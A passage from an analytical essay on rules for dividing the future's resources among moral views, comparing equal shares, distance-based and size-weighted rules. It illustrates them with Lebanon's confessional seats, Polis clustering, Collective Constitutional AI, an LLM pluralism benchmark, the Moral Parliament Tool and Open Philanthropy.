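An earlier method from Berriaud and Wattenhofer does better. They imagine a voter at every point within a certain radius of at least one view. Each voter splits one vote equally among the views within that radius, and a view's share is its fraction of the total vote. Adding more levels to a crowded stretch of the line brings in hardly any new voters. Their proofs cover only Euclidean space, which is why links and classes were used in the later paper.

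Maximising diversity also works well for long rows. Leinster and Cobbold mention e^(−d) as a common formula for turning a distance d into a similarity. It makes levels 1 apart 37% similar and levels 0.1 apart 90% similar. The results below use this formula for the family and treat the other three views as completely different. The imaginary voters have a radius of 0.25, so levels more than 0.5 apart don't compete for votes.

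| Levels listed | Equal shares | Radius averaging | Imaginary voters | Maximum diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, in steps of 1 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 65.2% |
| 101, in steps of 0.1 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| 1,001, in steps of 0.01 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 87.5% | 66.7% |

Under the last two rules, the family's share soon stops growing as the steps get finer. Organisers who used either rule would have to decide how long the row is, rather than how finely to divide the family. Under maximum diversity, the family of 101 gets 33% if one unit of critical level counts as a distance of 0.1 rather than 1, and 94% if it counts as 10.

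### The reward for being different

Under radius averaging, two identical entries share one portion, so groups that come to agree can't keep two shares by staying registered separately, provided the organisers measure distances accurately. But agreeing still reduces the groups' combined share. When the tradition's sects are 0.2 apart, the tradition gets 35% of the future. If they settle their differences, it gets 25%, and if they drift apart to the limit, it gets 50%.

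Some sects would drift apart even without the incentive of a larger share, and supporters of equal shares may think these sects deserve more, since a single share doesn't satisfy two groups that really want different things. The rule is harder to defend when people become different in order to get the larger share.

Organisers might try to prevent this by basing distances on binding plans. Suppose they set the distance between two views equal to the fraction of resources that the groups would use differently. The three sects now want exactly the same thing, but each commits a fraction x of its share to some eccentric project of its own that it doesn't care about. For x up to 0.5, the tradition's joint share is 0.25 + 0.5x. The amount left for what the sects really want is

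(1 − x)(0.25 + 0.5x),

which is largest when x is a quarter. The tradition then gets 37.5% of the future and wastes a quarter of it, but it still has 28.1% for its real plans, compared with 25% if it had been honest.

More sects make this worse. With a very large number of them, the tradition does best by wasting about 42% of its share. It then gets 87.5% of the future, with 51% of the total going to what it wants and 36% to projects whose only purpose is to make the sects look different. The other three views get about 4% each. If they respond in the same way, they will waste resources too.

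Even if everyone is sincere, the rule favours views with internal variety over uniform ones. In the example, the Kantians get 21.7% because they agree with one another, while the tradition gets 35% because its members disagree. Large groups would benefit, since 600 people have more room for disagreement than 100 do. Group size would therefore regain some of the influence that equal shares were meant to remove.

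The rule also can't distinguish copying from independent agreement. Berriaud and colleagues illustrate this with a feed of 26 posts, six of which are similar posts by unconnected users. An attacker then adds 20 versions of another post. If every post had an equal chance, the attacker's posts would take up nearly half of the feed, but the rule cuts them to about the share of a few independent posts. It also reduces the chances of the six genuine posts. Berriaud and colleagues accept this because any protection against redundancy affects both copies and independent agreement if they look the same on the chosen measure.

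This may be a smaller problem for a supporter of equal shares than for a news site. Two peoples who arrive at the same doctrine separately would use a galaxy in the same way, so one portion serves them both. But if equal shares are meant to give views that might be correct a fair chance, the rule ignores relevant evidence, because independent agreement, unlike copying, is some evidence for a doctrine.

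### Choosing the distance and the limit

Berriaud and colleagues take the distance as given and say that people should choose it transparently and by agreement. They also leave the limit open, but suggest how to set it for a news feed. The organisers would estimate how different two posts can be and still reinforce the same claim, then choose the limit that makes the bound on attackers smallest. An attacker who knows the limit can place copies just beyond it, but those copies may no longer persuade anyone of the original claim.

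This works less well for moral views. Sects that differ by just more than the limit would each get a full share without having to persuade anyone. Setting the limit therefore means deciding how much disagreement makes two views fully separate, much as counting views means deciding how much makes them two rather than one.

The limit has a further oddity. Here are the shares for A, B and C when we change the limit and keep the distances the same:

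| Limit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 32.7% | 34.7% |

When the limit is very small, A and B never share a class. When it is very large, all three views are in the same class at most radii and divide the total equally, so an organiser who chose a high limit to catch every possible copy would miss almost all of them. In both cases the result is close to the equal-share rule, and splitting a view again increases its combined share.

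Choosing the distance is at least as difficult. Leinster and Cobbold concede that there is "no canonical way" to assign similarities. In one of their examples, butterflies in a rainforest canopy look more diverse than those nearer the ground on most versions of the measure if all species count as completely different. If species of the same genus instead get a similarity of 0.5, a figure they say they chose arbitrarily, the butterflies nearer the ground look more diverse on most versions. They reply that diversity depends on which characteristics people care about, so they expect different answers. Unlike an ecologist, who can publish both answers, organisers have to choose one, because they can give away each galaxy only once.

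Measuring the difference between two groups' views by the fraction of resources they would use differently ignores how much the difference matters to them. Two sects might agree about everything except one altar, which takes up a billionth of a galaxy, and each might think that the other's altar ruins the whole galaxy. They are nearly exact clones by this measure, but they may be further apart than the Kantians and the utilitarians if we measure how bad each group thinks the other's plan is. The second measure may not be symmetric, since one sect could think the other's plan is terrible while the other thinks the first's is only slightly wrong. Leinster and Meckes show that their main result fails when similarities aren't symmetric, and Berriaud and colleagues require symmetric distances.

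Organisers could ask people questions and measure how often their answers differ, much as the discussion platform Polis does when it groups participants by opinion. The distance between two views would then depend on which questions are asked. If two sects disagree on one question out of ten, they are 0.1 apart. If someone adds ten questions about altars and the sects disagree on all of them, they are 0.55 apart and count as fully separate. The sects could then gain a larger combined share through added questions, as they could before by adding names to the register.

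Still, arguing about distances has the advantage that the two sides can compromise. When organisers count the views of Annie, Bob and Claudia, they get either two or three, which gives Claudia half of the future or a third. No whole number lies between two and three, so one side has to lose. Suppose instead that one side puts the two worshippers, Annie and Bob, 0.1 apart and the other puts them 0.4 apart. With a limit of 0.5, Claudia would get 46.7% or 36.7%. The two sides can settle on 0.25, which gives her 41.7%. A mistake of 0.03 in the distance would change her share by only one percentage point, so there is less to gain from fighting over each judgement.

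There would be many more judgements to make, though, because a list of 100 views has 4,950 pairs, and someone would have a reason to lobby over each pair. Organisers would probably need one formula for all of them, which they could settle on before anyone knew how far apart it would place particular views. A group could then rig its view's distance from the others only by changing the formula for everyone.

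People who agree on what the formula should measure would probably find it easier to agree on a distance between views than on a list of views, because they can compromise on a number in between. That compromise is harder to justify if some want to compare plans for galaxies and others want to compare reasons or histories. The distance between the religious and secular utilitarians is zero if we compare their plans and large if we compare their reasons, and a number halfway between would not measure the difference in either one.

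## How existing systems decide which views to list

Governments, foundations and researchers already list views or communities and decide what each entry should get. They are dividing much less than the whole future, but they too have had to choose what counts as one entry. Some of their lists are old enough to show what happens when the population changes.

### Lebanon's recognised communities

Lebanon's parliament has 128 seats, half for Christians and half for Muslims, with the Druze included in the Muslim half. Electoral law divides each half among religious communities in fixed numbers. The population figures below are estimates for 2023.

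| Community | Seats | Share of seats | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 34 | 26.6% | 16.0% |
| Greek Orthodox | 14 | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| Other Christians | 16 | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Sunni | 27 | 21.1% | 31.2% |
| Shia | 27 | 21.1% | 32.2% |
| Druze | 8 | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Alawite | 2 | 1.6% | 0.6%, with Ismailis |

Lebanon's parliament applies the equal-share rule to two groups (n = 2), Christians and Muslims, and divides the seats within each half roughly by population. Christians make up about 30% of the population and hold half of the seats, while the Maronites' share of the Christian seats roughly matches their share of the Christian population.

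Lebanon recognises 18 religious communities, of which 12 are Christian, five are Muslim or Druze, and one is Jewish. Parliament would be very different if each community had an equal share of the seats. The Christian communities would hold two thirds of them, while Sunnis and Shias, who are more than 60% of the population, would hold 11% between them.

Lebanon's system for recognising religious communities goes back to a decree issued in 1936 by the French authorities, who then governed the country. The most recent addition was the Coptic Church in 1996. A group that wants recognition submits its doctrine and moral principles to the government, which checks them against the constitution and public values. The group must also show that it has enough members to last. It can instead apply for inclusion under a community that is already recognised. Recognised communities apply their own law to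 marriage and divorce. Members of unrecognised groups, such as the Baha'is, often register under another religion to get the documents they need.

Recognition doesn't guarantee a seat. The Ismailis have none of their own, and several small Christian communities share one.

Suppose half of the Maronites founded a separate church. They would have to persuade the Lebanese government to recognise it and then parliament to reserve seats for it. Even if they succeeded, Christians would still have 64 seats in total, so any seats gained would come from other Christians. Similarly, when shares are divided equally at each fork of a family tree, a split within one main branch can't take anything from the other.

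Because the shares are fixed, they stop matching the population as it changes. From 1932 to 1972, Christians and Muslims held seats in Lebanon's parliament in a ratio of six to five. The state hasn't held a census since 1932, but by the 1960s Muslims had good reason to think they were the majority, since they had more children and Christians were emigrating faster. Christian politicians refused to change the ratio, and the dispute was one of the causes of the civil war that began in 1975. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which ended the war, set the present equal division between Christians and Muslims. It also raised the number of seats from 99 to 108, and an electoral law of 1992 raised it to 128. The larger parliament made the new division easier to accept, because no community ended up with fewer seats than before the war. The Alawites, who had had no seats, got two.

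A fixed list is also a poor guide to what anyone believes. Lebanon reserves seats by religious community, not by moral view. Everyone in a district votes on all of its seats, so a Maronite deputy may owe his seat to Muslim voters. Few Lebanese parties have a distinct ideology, and two deputies from the same community can disagree about nearly everything. The constitution provides for a chamber elected without regard to religion and a separate senate for the communities, but Lebanon still has only one chamber, whose seats are divided among the communities.

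### How Polis finds its groups

Polis is an online consultation tool with no register of groups. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, report that local and national bodies have used it in decisions that affected legislation. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also write statements for others to vote on. The software then sorts people by how they voted:

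1. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
2. It finds the two directions in which people's votes vary most, a method called principal component analysis, and places everyone on a flat map.
3. It divides the map into k groups. Starting with k centres, it assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats. Statisticians call this k-means clustering.
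4. It tries several values of k and compares them by their silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are close to their own group and far from the next nearest one.

The Computational Democracy Project is the nonprofit behind Polis. Its *Opinion Groups* describes the groups Polis produces as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other.

The statistics still leave many decisions to people. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with about 6.5 million votes in total. Polis's developers allow the software to choose only between two and five groups, so it can't choose one even if everybody agrees. Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two, 20 had three, six had four and three had five.

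Polis recalculates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the number of groups also depends on the order of the votes. Gelauff kept the other settings but grouped people from scratch using their final votes. The number of groups stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that either number is more correct. But if each group received an equal share of something, the same votes would have led to different shares in more than a third of these conversations, depending on the method.

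The organiser of a conversation also influences the groups. In a typical case, the organiser wrote 23 statements before the conversation opened, and organisers can reject statements that participants add. Here too, adding statements about altars could push two sects apart. If our thousand people voted only on everyday ethics, Polis might report one religious group and one secular group, which would give the tradition half of the future. If they voted on plans for galaxies, they might divide into the seven views found by comparing verdicts, but Polis would report at most five groups.

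### Equal say for unequal groups

Polis doesn't hand out shares, but it does treat groups equally when it looks for common ground. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the calculation. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a random member agrees with a statement:

(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2).

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to a half when nobody has voted. The software then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. A small group united against a statement can therefore keep the statement's score low, even if everyone else supports it. According to the same page, scores can vary a lot with the choice of groups.

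The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used this score to choose principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults, who wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, offensive or unclear, which left 275. Polis found two groups. The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 people recruited.

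The researchers ranked the statements by score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing set of principles. The last statements included scored about 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs roughly 85% support in each to reach that score, while it would need 90% with three groups and 94% with five.

A lower score for every statement wouldn't have mattered, because the researchers were filling a fixed number of places. But counting one group as two can also change the order of the statements, for example when 95% of group A and 78% of group B support statement X, while 85% of A and 88% of B support statement Y.

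| | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A counted once | 0.95 × 0.78 = 0.741 | 0.85 × 0.88 = 0.748 |
| A counted as two groups with the same opinions | 0.95² × 0.78 = 0.704 | 0.85² × 0.88 = 0.636 |

Y is ahead in the first row and X in the second. A's opinion enters the product twice, as a party's gain does in Nash bargaining when it sends two negotiators. Raising each group's number to the power of its share of participants would remove the effect, but it would also give large groups more weight, and the point of multiplying was to protect small groups. In this exercise the effect would probably have changed the results only for statements near the cut-off, since Huang and colleagues found that participants mostly agreed with one another.

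The researchers also had to count ideas. Many participants had submitted nearly the same statement, and including every version would have given some ideas undue weight. Three people therefore merged similar statements by hand, working separately and then settling their differences. For example, they combined two statements about giving users honest and helpful information. The researchers used software to group the participants, but didn't rely on it to decide when two statements meant the same thing.

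### Counting the viewpoints an AI leaves out

Some researchers now count views to grade chatbots. The Overton window is the range of opinions that people in a society treat as reasonable, and an answer is "Overton-pluralistic" if it covers that whole range. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a score for this. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60, on subjects such as gun control, religion and family life. Participants wrote their own answers, voted on other people's, and rated how well eight AI models' answers represented their view.

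The researchers grouped participants with a method adapted from Polis and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5. The model's main score on a question is the fraction of viewpoints it covers, however many people hold them. This applies the equal-share rule to scores instead of resources. A second score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, as headcount does.

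On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. One answer covered two of them, support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%), so it scored 33% with equal weights and 66% by headcount. The gap can be much wider than this, in both directions:

| Question and model | Viewpoints covered | Equal weights | By headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control, o4-mini | 2 of 6 | 33% | 66% |
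| Gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 13 | 15% | 82% |
| Death penalty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 9 | 22% | 3% |
| Diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 of 4 | 25% | 2% |

About 60 people answered each question, so the 2% in the last row is one person, whose viewpoint is worth a quarter of the marks. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights may be impractical when there are many rare viewpoints, so they also report the second score.

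They dropped Polis's limit of five groups. For each question, they tried 54 combinations of settings, including minimum group sizes of one, three and five people, and kept the one with the highest silhouette coefficient. The number of viewpoints on the 15 most political questions ranged from three, on transgender rights, to 19, on dismissing government workers. Twelve of the 15 questions had more than five. With about 60 people divided into 19 groups, each viewpoint had an average of roughly three people.

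There is good evidence that the groups aren't just noise. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from outsiders. But 49% is still high. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the method may be separating similar viewpoints with subtle differences, and the average silhouette coefficient of 0.38 also indicates some overlap. If so, equal weighting counts several times what a coarser method would treat as one view. If the majority on gun control had been split into three groups, all satisfied with the answer above, the same answer would have covered four of eight viewpoints and scored 50%.

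*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies the method to politics, measuring how many factions of lawmakers a compromise statement satisfies. In a toy example with factions of five, four, two and two members, a statement that satisfies only the two largest factions gets a score of 50%, although those factions contain 69% of the lawmakers.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's comments into non-overlapping claims and checks how many an AI's answer covers. This avoids grouping people, but a view whose adherents make ten claims counts for more than one whose adherents make two. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that researchers need to remove paraphrases before counting, and that the resulting list depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible.

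An AI asked to count the views might count too many. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests language models on identifying the distinct opinions in a discussion, and even leading models tended to find too many. Under the equal-share rule, this error would favour the views that people had expressed in the greatest variety of ways.

### Worldviews built from parts

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool is an online version of the imaginary parliament for people unsure which moral view is right. Users pick worldviews such as utilitarianism or Kantianism from a menu, give each a number of delegates, and see how the delegates would divide a budget among charitable projects.

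The developers build each worldview from numbers between 0 and 1. These set how much weight it gives to different kinds of beneficiary (humans, birds and mammals, fish, invertebrates), to present and future people, to creating good things as opposed to preventing bad ones, to pleasure, flourishing and justice, and to risk. For example, their hedonist worldview gives full weight to pleasure and none to flourishing, while their Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to other animals.

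Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, adapt the method to medicine and explain how it turns values into recommendations. Experts estimate how much good a project does and who benefits, and a worldview's weights determine how much of that good counts. Suppose 80% of a vaccine project's benefits go to children and 20% to the elderly. Under a worldview that gives children a weight of 1 and the elderly 0.5, 90% of the total counts. Users therefore don't need to know anything about vaccines, and they can reuse the same worldviews for other decisions.

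The healthcare version illustrates this with six invented participants, including a utilitarian, a libertarian and one who follows the "rule of rescue", which gives priority to people in immediate danger. Given a budget for fighting COVID-19, the rule-of-rescue participant favours antiviral drugs for hospitals, while the libertarian favours voluntary vaccination and strongly opposes enforcing mask rules.

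Because the components are numbers, there are infinitely many possible worldviews, as there are with critical levels, and someone has to decide which ones to list. The components also limit what the list can contain. The religious and secular utilitarians would have identical entries, because no component records their reasons. The people who value wild nature would struggle to find an entry at all, because the original components describe benefits to creatures and have no obvious place for an untouched planet. Clatterbuck and colleagues let users add components, which helps, but someone must first notice that one is missing.

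The effect of a split depends on how users assign delegates. If they follow headcount and add a delegate for each person who holds a worldview, as the healthcare version suggests, a split changes nothing at the start. If they follow equal shares and give each entry one delegate, a split can shift the budget. For example, when each worldview controls its own part of the budget, adding a second, slightly different utilitarian worldview to the six healthcare worldviews raises the utilitarian part from 16.7% to 28.6%. The tool also offers a rule called maximin, which chooses the allocation that is best for the least satisfied worldview. Adding an exact copy of a worldview has no effect on maximin, but adding a new worldview under which almost every project scores badly could determine the whole outcome.

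The developers have also modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do good as effectively as possible. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of members leaned towards utilitarianism, 12% towards other kinds of consequentialism, 8% towards virtue ethics and 3.5% towards deontology, while 9.5% chose "other". The developers gave two thirds of the delegates to utilitarians, split among several varieties of utilitarianism. With the same delegates, different decision methods gave very different results. Following the most popular worldview sent the money to reducing catastrophic risks, ranked-choice voting sent it to shrimp welfare, and bargaining spread it across many causes.

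If views got equal shares, the split would depend on which answers the survey listed. With its five answers, utilitarians would get 20% of the budget. About a quarter of them leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which counts suffering but not pleasure. If the survey had listed that as a sixth answer, the two kinds of utilitarians together would have got 33%. "Other" would have got as much as any named view, though the people who ticked it may have had nothing in common.

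The developers built the tool mainly for teaching, but they still spent many hours arguing over the numbers and struggled to agree. They often thought that several sets of numbers would represent the same worldview equally well.

### A foundation's portfolio of worldviews

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has divided its money among worldviews. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation at the time, explained the approach in a 2016 essay called "Worldview Diversification". Some choices between causes depend on questions that nobody knows how to settle, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's. If chickens matter even a few per cent as much as people, campaigns against battery cages might look better than anything that helps humans. Karnofsky didn't want everything to depend on one uncertain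 number, so he proposed giving substantial resources to each worldview that he and his colleagues found highly plausible.

In a 2018 update, he separated worldviews by whether they focus on the very long-term future or on people and animals alive in the coming decades, and by whether they give animals substantial weight. He expected to recommend at least half of the money for long-term worldviews and about a tenth for "straightforward charity", which mostly meant well-tested health programmes in poor countries. He based these unequal shares on judgements about plausibility and how much good the money could do, so being on the list didn't guarantee funding for a worldview.

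With equal shares, the total for long-term worldviews would have depended on how the organisation counted them. Two yes-or-no questions give four worldviews, two of which focus on the long term, so those two would together get half. But the question about animals matters less to people whose main aim is to prevent human extinction. If the organisation had therefore merged the two long-term worldviews, there would have been three worldviews in all, and the long-term one would have got a third. Karnofsky could avoid this problem because he was free to set the long-term total first and divide it later.

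The organisation has since changed how it divides its work. In 2021, it created two portfolios with separate leaders, one for the long-term future and one for global health and wellbeing. Animal welfare became part of the second, although the 2018 scheme had treated concern for animals as one of the main dividing lines. The organisation later renamed the long-term portfolio Global Catastrophic Risks. The new name describes a set of problems rather than a moral view, since people can support work on pandemics without caring especially about the distant future. In 2024, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation withdrew from several areas, including the welfare of wild animals and the possible moral status of digital minds. After the organisation changed its own name to Coefficient Giving, it began offering funds for particular causes that other donors can join.

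A donor is entitled to drop a worldview from its list without showing that the view has become less plausible or lost adherents. But if the people dividing up the future could do the same, people who value wild nature would want a firmer guarantee that their view would stay on the list.

### Law, statistics and judgement

| System | What counts as one entry | Who decides | What each entry gets | Effect of splitting one entry in two |
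|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | A recognised religious community | Government and parliament | A fixed number of seats | None, unless parliament changes the law |
| Polis | A cluster of voters | Developers, organisers and participants | An equal say in the consensus score | Its opinion counts twice |
| Overton benchmark | A cluster of voters | Researchers | Equal marks, or marks by size | It counts twice with equal marks, but not by size |
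| Moral Parliament Tool | A set of numerical weights | Developers and users | Delegates | Depends on how users assign delegates |
| Open Philanthropy | A broad worldview | Senior staff and funders | A budget set by judgement | None, unless staff change the budget |

A great advantage of a legal list is that people can't lengthen it by themselves. In Lebanon, a Maronite who founds a new church gets no seats for doing so. But the deputies who would have to change the list were elected under it, and they have little reason to reduce their own communities' seats. Anyone who set up a legal list for dividing galaxies among views would need a way to revise it without the consent of the people whose views would lose.

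Statistical grouping can track changes in opinion without a new law. It also makes it harder for a sect to become several just by declaring that it has split, since three sects that vote alike will be put in one group whatever they call themselves. But the number of groups depends on the settings. Polis never chooses more than five, while a method adapted from it found 19 in a much smaller crowd. Organisers could fix the settings before anybody voted so that they couldn't choose the count they liked best, but they would still face strategic voting. A sect that wanted its own group could have its members vote oddly on statements they didn't care about, much as it could adopt eccentric projects to increase its distance from the others. Polis also makes it easy to take part without proving who you are, so a few people with many accounts might be able to create their own group.

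A foundation's staff can use judgement to spot tricks that software would miss, such as presenting one worldview under two names or inventing a new one only to attract money. They can also keep a view's budget unchanged when its adherents quarrel. But outsiders have to trust the staff, and a view that few of them sympathize with may never be listed.

Organisers can combine the three approaches, as the constitution exercise did to some extent. Software grouped the participants, people merged the duplicate statements, and the researchers set the number of ideas by a rule that didn't depend on what the statements said. For the future, organisers might let software propose groups, have a panel check whether any group has staged a split to gain extra shares, and fix the list by law for a set period.

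None of the five systems combines equal shares for every entry, permanent ownership of resources, and a list that people can add to themselves. Lebanon's shares last, but newcomers can't simply claim one. Polis and the benchmark weight groups equally, but only to produce a score that researchers can recalculate. Users of the Moral Parliament Tool can add any worldview they like because the budget is imaginary, and a foundation can correct a mistake with next year's grants. Dividing the galaxies equally among views, while letting people add new ones, would combine all three features.

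## Mixing equal shares with size, and whether views should have equal standing at all

Organisers who can't agree on how to count views could make the count matter less. If a view's share depends partly on its number of adherents, small views can still get more than under the headcount rule, and large groups gain less by registering several times. Organisers could raise each view's size to a power, or guarantee every view a minimum and divide the rest by headcount.

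### Raising sizes to a power

Suppose a view with s adherents has weight s^t, and its share is its weight divided by the total weight of all views. If t is 0, every view has weight 1 and the shares are equal. If t is 1, each view's share is proportional to its number of adherents.

If the view splits into k equal parts, each part has a weight of (s/k)^t, so together they have

k × (s/k)^t = k^(1−t) × s^t.

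Splitting therefore multiplies the group's weight by k^(1−t). This explains the pattern in the Bitcoin rewards, where powers below 1 favoured splitting and powers above 1 favoured merging.

Under the square-root rule, for example, the religious tradition's three sects together have √3 (about 1.73) times the weight of the undivided tradition, which is why its share rose from 42% to 55%. An unequal split also adds weight, but less than an equal one. Splitting into groups of 500 and 100 raises the tradition's weight by 32%, compared with 41% for two equal halves.

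Moving t closer to 1 reduces the reward for splitting, but it also reduces the protection for small views. When t is 0.9, splitting into three raises the tradition's share only from 56% to 59%, but the utilitarians get 11%, barely more than the 10% they would get by headcount.

### Guaranteeing a minimum

With a 5% floor for each of the four views, 20% of the resources goes to the floors and the other 80% is divided by headcount. The tradition, with 60% of the headcount, gets 5% plus 60% of the 80%, or 53%. If it splits into three sects, there are six views and the floors take 30%. Its sects together then get 15% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, or 57%.

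In general, if f is the floor and h is a group's fraction of all adherents, splitting into k views raises the group's share by

(k − 1) × f × (1 − h).

Small groups gain more from splitting. The tradition gains 4 percentage points by splitting into three, while the utilitarians would gain 9, going from 13% to 22%.

A 5% floor can't support more than 20 views. If the tradition registered 17 sects, the floors would use up all the resources, and the tradition would get 85%. Organisers could instead set aside a fixed pool, such as 20% of the resources, and divide it equally among all the views. With four views, this gives the same shares as the 5% floor. But the tradition can never get more than 68%, however often it splits, and the utilitarians always keep at least 8%.

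The last column of the table shows what happens if one utilitarian leaves to found a view of her own.

| Rule | Tradition | Kantian | Utilitarian and wild nature, each | Tradition as three sects | New view with one adherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Square root of size | 42% | 24% | 17% | 55% | 1.7% |
| Size to the power 0.77 | 52% | 22% | 13% | 58% | 0.4% |
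| 5% floor | 53% | 21% | 13% | 57% | 5.1% |
| 20% pool | 53% | 21% | 13% | 58% | 4.1% |
| Headcount | 60% | 20% | 10% | 60% | 0.1% |

A power of 0.77 gives the two smallest views the same 13% as the floor does. The tradition gains about 6 percentage points by splitting under that power and 4 under the floor, so the floor rewards splitting into large sects less, but it rewards forming tiny ones much more. Under the floor, the woman who leaves the utilitarians goes from a hundredth of their 13% to a 5.1% share, about 39 times as much, while under the 0.77 power her share only triples.

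A floor therefore needs a minimum size more than a power rule does. But if every group splits into as many views of the minimum size as it can, shares under both rules move back towards headcount, as they did under equal shares. De Frutos's theorem still applies, so no mixture of this kind can completely remove the rewards for splitting and merging. Whether protecting small views is worth that drawback depends on why they should get more than their headcount.

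### What a view's size can tell us

One argument for equal standing is that views often grow for reasons unrelated to their merits. Suppose the tradition grows by 1% a year through births while the other groups stay the same size. After 70 years it has about 1,200 members out of 1,600, and its share by headcount has risen from 60% to 75%, though it has persuaded no one. If it instead conquers the Kantians and forces them to convert, its headcount share rises to 80%. Under equal shares, births leave its share at 25%. Conquest raises it to 33%, and the two groups that stayed out of the war gain just as much.

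The number of views also depends on history, though. Kings and wars have caused schisms as well as conversions. A church that burned its heretics may count as one view, while a church that tolerated them may count as seven. Equal shares correct for the accidents that made some views large, but not for those that split some traditions into many views.

Small views may also be right. Every widely accepted moral idea presumably began with a few people, and dividing the future by headcount would have given those people almost nothing. But there can be many small views, and most of them must be wrong if they contradict one another. If there is a 50% chance that the correct view is among 100 small ones, each has on average a 0.5% chance of being correct. That is a reason to give each view a share in proportion to that chance, which could be far below an equal share.

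Supporters can add that variety is useful even when most of the views are mistaken. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) finds it plausible that a population with diverse beliefs learns faster than a uniform one, though he adds that for every Copernicus or Galileo there are hundreds of scientists who are misguided or unlucky. He is discussing disagreements about facts, but if the point extends to morality, it justifies letting each view try out its ideas somewhere. One galaxy would be plenty for that, so the argument doesn't show that a view should get a quarter of all galaxies.

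Some people value variety for its own sake, but moral views disagree about this. Tomasik mentions diversity as a value that many people hold but he doesn't find important. Someone like him would think that dividing the future equally for the sake of variety favors one side of this disagreement.

### Respect for people and respect for views

Critics of equal standing can say that people, but not views, deserve equal respect. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own talents, social position or conception of the good. He calls this starting point "fair between individuals as moral persons". A rule that sets aside six times as much per utilitarian as per believer seems to treat people unequally.

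However, the veil doesn't clearly favour headcount. Suppose a woman behind it knows how many people hold each view but not which view is hers. She has a 60% chance of belonging to the tradition. Let h be a view's fraction of the population, s its share of the future, and u(s) the value she would place on that share if the view were hers. If every view gets something in the division she likes best, moving a little from one view to another makes no difference to her. So h × u′(s) is the same for every view, where u′(s) is the rate at which u(s) rises with s.

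- If she values shares linearly, no such balance exists, and she would give everything to the tradition. The expected share for her own view is then 60%, compared with 42% under headcount and 25% under equal shares.
- If u(s) is the logarithm of s, then u′(s) is 1/s. The ratio h/s must be the same for every view, so she chooses headcount.
- If u(s) is −1/s, which makes very small shares much worse, then u′(s) is 1/s². She chooses shares in proportion to the square root of size.
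- If she cares only about the worst result she might face, she chooses equal shares.

So the power t can be read as measuring how much people fear ending up in a neglected minority. Rawls denied that people behind the veil could calculate odds like these, and argued that they would concentrate on the worst position. Applied to shares for views, his reasoning supports equality, though he was choosing principles for a society's basic institutions, not dividing galaxies. It also brings back the problem of how to count views. If the three sects want different temples, membership in each sect is a separate position, and protecting the worst position gives each sect a full share.

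A second objection is that a view has no interests of its own. When utilitarianism's share shrinks, the harm falls on utilitarians or on those they would have helped. Supporters of equal shares can reply that counting adherents ignores many of those who would have been helped, because wild animals and future people can't be counted as adherents of any view.

However, equal shares are a poor way to include them. Tomasik describes a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would eliminate most wild habitats to end the suffering there. Giving the two views equal shares would give equal weight to two opinions about animals, but not to the animals themselves. To give the animals weight, organisers would have to decide directly whose interests count, and the views they are trying to treat equally differ on this.

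The objection about invented views is the hardest to answer. Under equal shares, one person could invent a doctrine and claim as much of the future as a faith with a billion believers. Even the square-root rule would give the faith only about 32,000 times as much as that person. Supporters of equal shares might require a minimum number of believers, or reply that a sincere view deserves its share however new it is, since the first opponents of a cruel practice may have very few allies.

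But the last defenders of a cruel practice may have few allies too. Tomasik imagines a farmer, Joe, who believes that African Americans should be slaves. Tomasik says that any compromise between Joe and the opponents of slavery would be more than 99% against it, because the opponents have far more power. If these were the only two views, equal shares would give Joe's view half of the future. Supporters of equal shares would no doubt, and rightly, exclude views that deny other people's basic rights. But then only views that pass a moral test would have equal standing, and people who hold the excluded views would have had no part in choosing the test.

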